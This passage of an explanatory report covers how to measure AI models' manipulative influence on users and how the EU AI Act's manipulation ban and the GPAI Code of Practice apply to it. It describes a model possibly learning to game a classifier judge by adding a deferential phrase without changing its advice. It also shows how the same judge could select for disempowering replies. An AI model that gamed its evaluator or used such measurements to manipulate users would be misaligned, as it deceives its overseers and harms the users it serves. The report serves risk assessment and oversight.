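A lower rate could also mean that the model had learned to satisfy the classifier. In their tests of preference models, Sharma and colleagues had Opus 4.5 judge which replies supported disempowerment. It sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". If a developer trained a model against that judge, the model might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice. The second measurement should therefore include a measure the training didn't use, preferably an experiment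 with people.

Human experiments for every new model would be expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users for routine checks and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives unusual results. This works only if simulated users react to a new model as people would, which is what existing ones do worst. Running human experiments on a few randomly chosen models that passed the simulation would show how often it misses a problem.

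### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
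2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken".
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

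The third condition is a counterfactual claim, like the ones behind the thyroid experiment, but it requires weaker proof than its wording suggests. According to the European Commission, authorities need a plausible causal link and enough evidence that the effect is likely, but they don't have to prove that any particular person changed their decision. They normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, although they can look at individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized. A randomized experiment suits the usual group-level assessment well because it estimates average effects.

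The ban doesn't require intent either, so it can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewarded them. It doesn't cover lawful persuasion, and it usually wouldn't cover a chatbot that occasionally makes things up if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. Effects don't count if they come from outside the system and the provider couldn't reasonably foresee them. The guidelines give the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their own life. A provider could dispute a causal claim on these grounds, so evidence of what users believed before the conversation would be valuable.

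The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. This condition excludes most of the influence in earlier examples. In the invented thyroid experiment, the offer strongly affected what users asked next, but an open offer isn't a manipulative technique and a blood test isn't a significant harm.

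Framing and omission are harder to classify. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. The guidelines also cite a European court ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A health assistant that steered people away from a diagnosis they urgently needed might therefore meet the second and third conditions without stating anything false.

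A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines aren't binding and each case needs its own assessment. The ban took effect in February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under it, so it is still unclear what evidence would persuade one to act.

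### The code of practice and developers' thresholds

The EU also has rules for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show that they are meeting their obligations under the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

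The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It singles out conversations with several exchanges, especially when people can't reasonably detect the influence. The definition is narrower than Article 5 in that it excludes harm to a few ordinary users, but broader in that it includes persuasion as well as deception and covers beliefs that haven't yet led to a decision.

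Signatories must test their models, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tests can include simulations or experiments with people, like those by Akbulut and colleagues. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the whole assessment before going ahead. This corresponds to the last step of the audit.

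Under the code, each developer sets its own thresholds, called risk tiers. These must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers must also leave a margin for error, for example in case their tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

These tiers have to be based on capabilities, although developers can add a model's tendencies and other measures. For persuasion, the choice of measure makes a large difference. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 21 percentage points for one openly persuasive conversation and about 1 point for eight weeks of covert persuasion. With a threshold of 10 points, the model would be in the higher tier on the first test and far below it on the second. Developers should report both results, because the first is closer to a test of capability and the second gives a better idea of what would happen if a company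 quietly changed its assistant.

Companies are still working out how to apply these rules. At one meeting, the code's signatories discussed how to identify realistic scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The three kinds of rule call for different evidence:

| Rule | What someone has to show | Useful evidence |
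|---|---|---|
| Article 5 ban | A banned technique is likely to change decisions and cause significant harm | Test conversations, a randomized experiment and data on the resulting harm |
| Code of practice | The provider has estimated the risk of large-scale manipulation and found it acceptable | Tests with people, simulations and monitoring after release |
| Developer's threshold | The model is below a measurable level, with a margin for error | The same test repeated on every new model |

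### Who can get the data

Only the developer can carry out every step of an audit, because it has the logs, can change the model, and can randomly send users different replies. It also has a commercial interest in the result.

The code usually requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any available record of the model's reasoning. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This access doesn't include users' conversations, so an evaluator could run an experiment like DeliberationBench, which needed no company logs, but couldn't repeat the screening of 1.5 million chats.

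The AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, gets a report on each one. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples also come from tests, not ordinary use.

Researchers can collect real conversations through data donation, but only from people willing to share them. Companies could also run the same analysis on their own logs. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that other developers could do this. The results would be easier to trust if an outside auditor chose the sample and checked some of the ratings.

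### What privacy costs the analysis, and what the analysis costs privacy

Sharma and colleagues worked mainly from ratings and group summaries, which contained illustrative phrases instead of long quotations. They didn't read users' conversations without permission. These limits protect users but make mistakes harder to find. During development, they noticed that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

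Privacy rules also limited the analyses to single conversations, and Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time. The analyses therefore couldn't show whether someone acted on advice and discussed the result in a later chat, or whether a belief lasted, even though the most important lines of inquiry may run over months.

Linking a person's conversations would fill this gap, but it would also create a record of how and why their views on health, politics and relationships changed. Adding belief ratings would make the record even more revealing. Volunteers can agree to this for a limited study. For everyone else, it seems better to accept less precise estimates than to keep such records permanently.

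### Using the same measurements to persuade

Any measurement that helps a developer reduce influence could also help someone increase it. For example, a company could run an experiment to find which of two replies is more influential, then use that reply instead of avoiding it. Yang and colleagues list economic and political manipulation among the ways people could deliberately misuse persuasive AI.

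Sharma and colleagues showed that the same judge can be used to select for or against disempowerment with little change. In their test of preference models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and a selection rule built with the judge, Opus 4.5, picked one. One rule always picked a reply that didn't support disempowerment if there was one, and the opposite rule always picked a reply that did.

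Suppose 30% of a model's replies are disempowering and it writes four independent replies to each prompt. The same measurement can be used to avoid disempowering replies or to seek them. The rule that avoids them selects one only when all four replies are disempowering, or 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of the time. The rule that seeks them selects one whenever at least one of the four is disempowering, or 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time.

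Screening results are less useful than experiments to a company that wants to influence users, because they show how often a behaviour occurs but not whether it works. Belief traces linked to individual users would be the most dangerous, since a company could use them to learn which arguments persuade which people. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing average effects and keeping individual traces private.

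Under the code, companies can use the results of independent evaluations only to assess and reduce risks, and can't train models on the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without permission. These limits don't apply to experiments a company runs itself. A similar rule for internal data would let the safety team measure what changes people's minds while keeping those measurements away from teams that train models to increase engagement or sales. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the company followed the rule.
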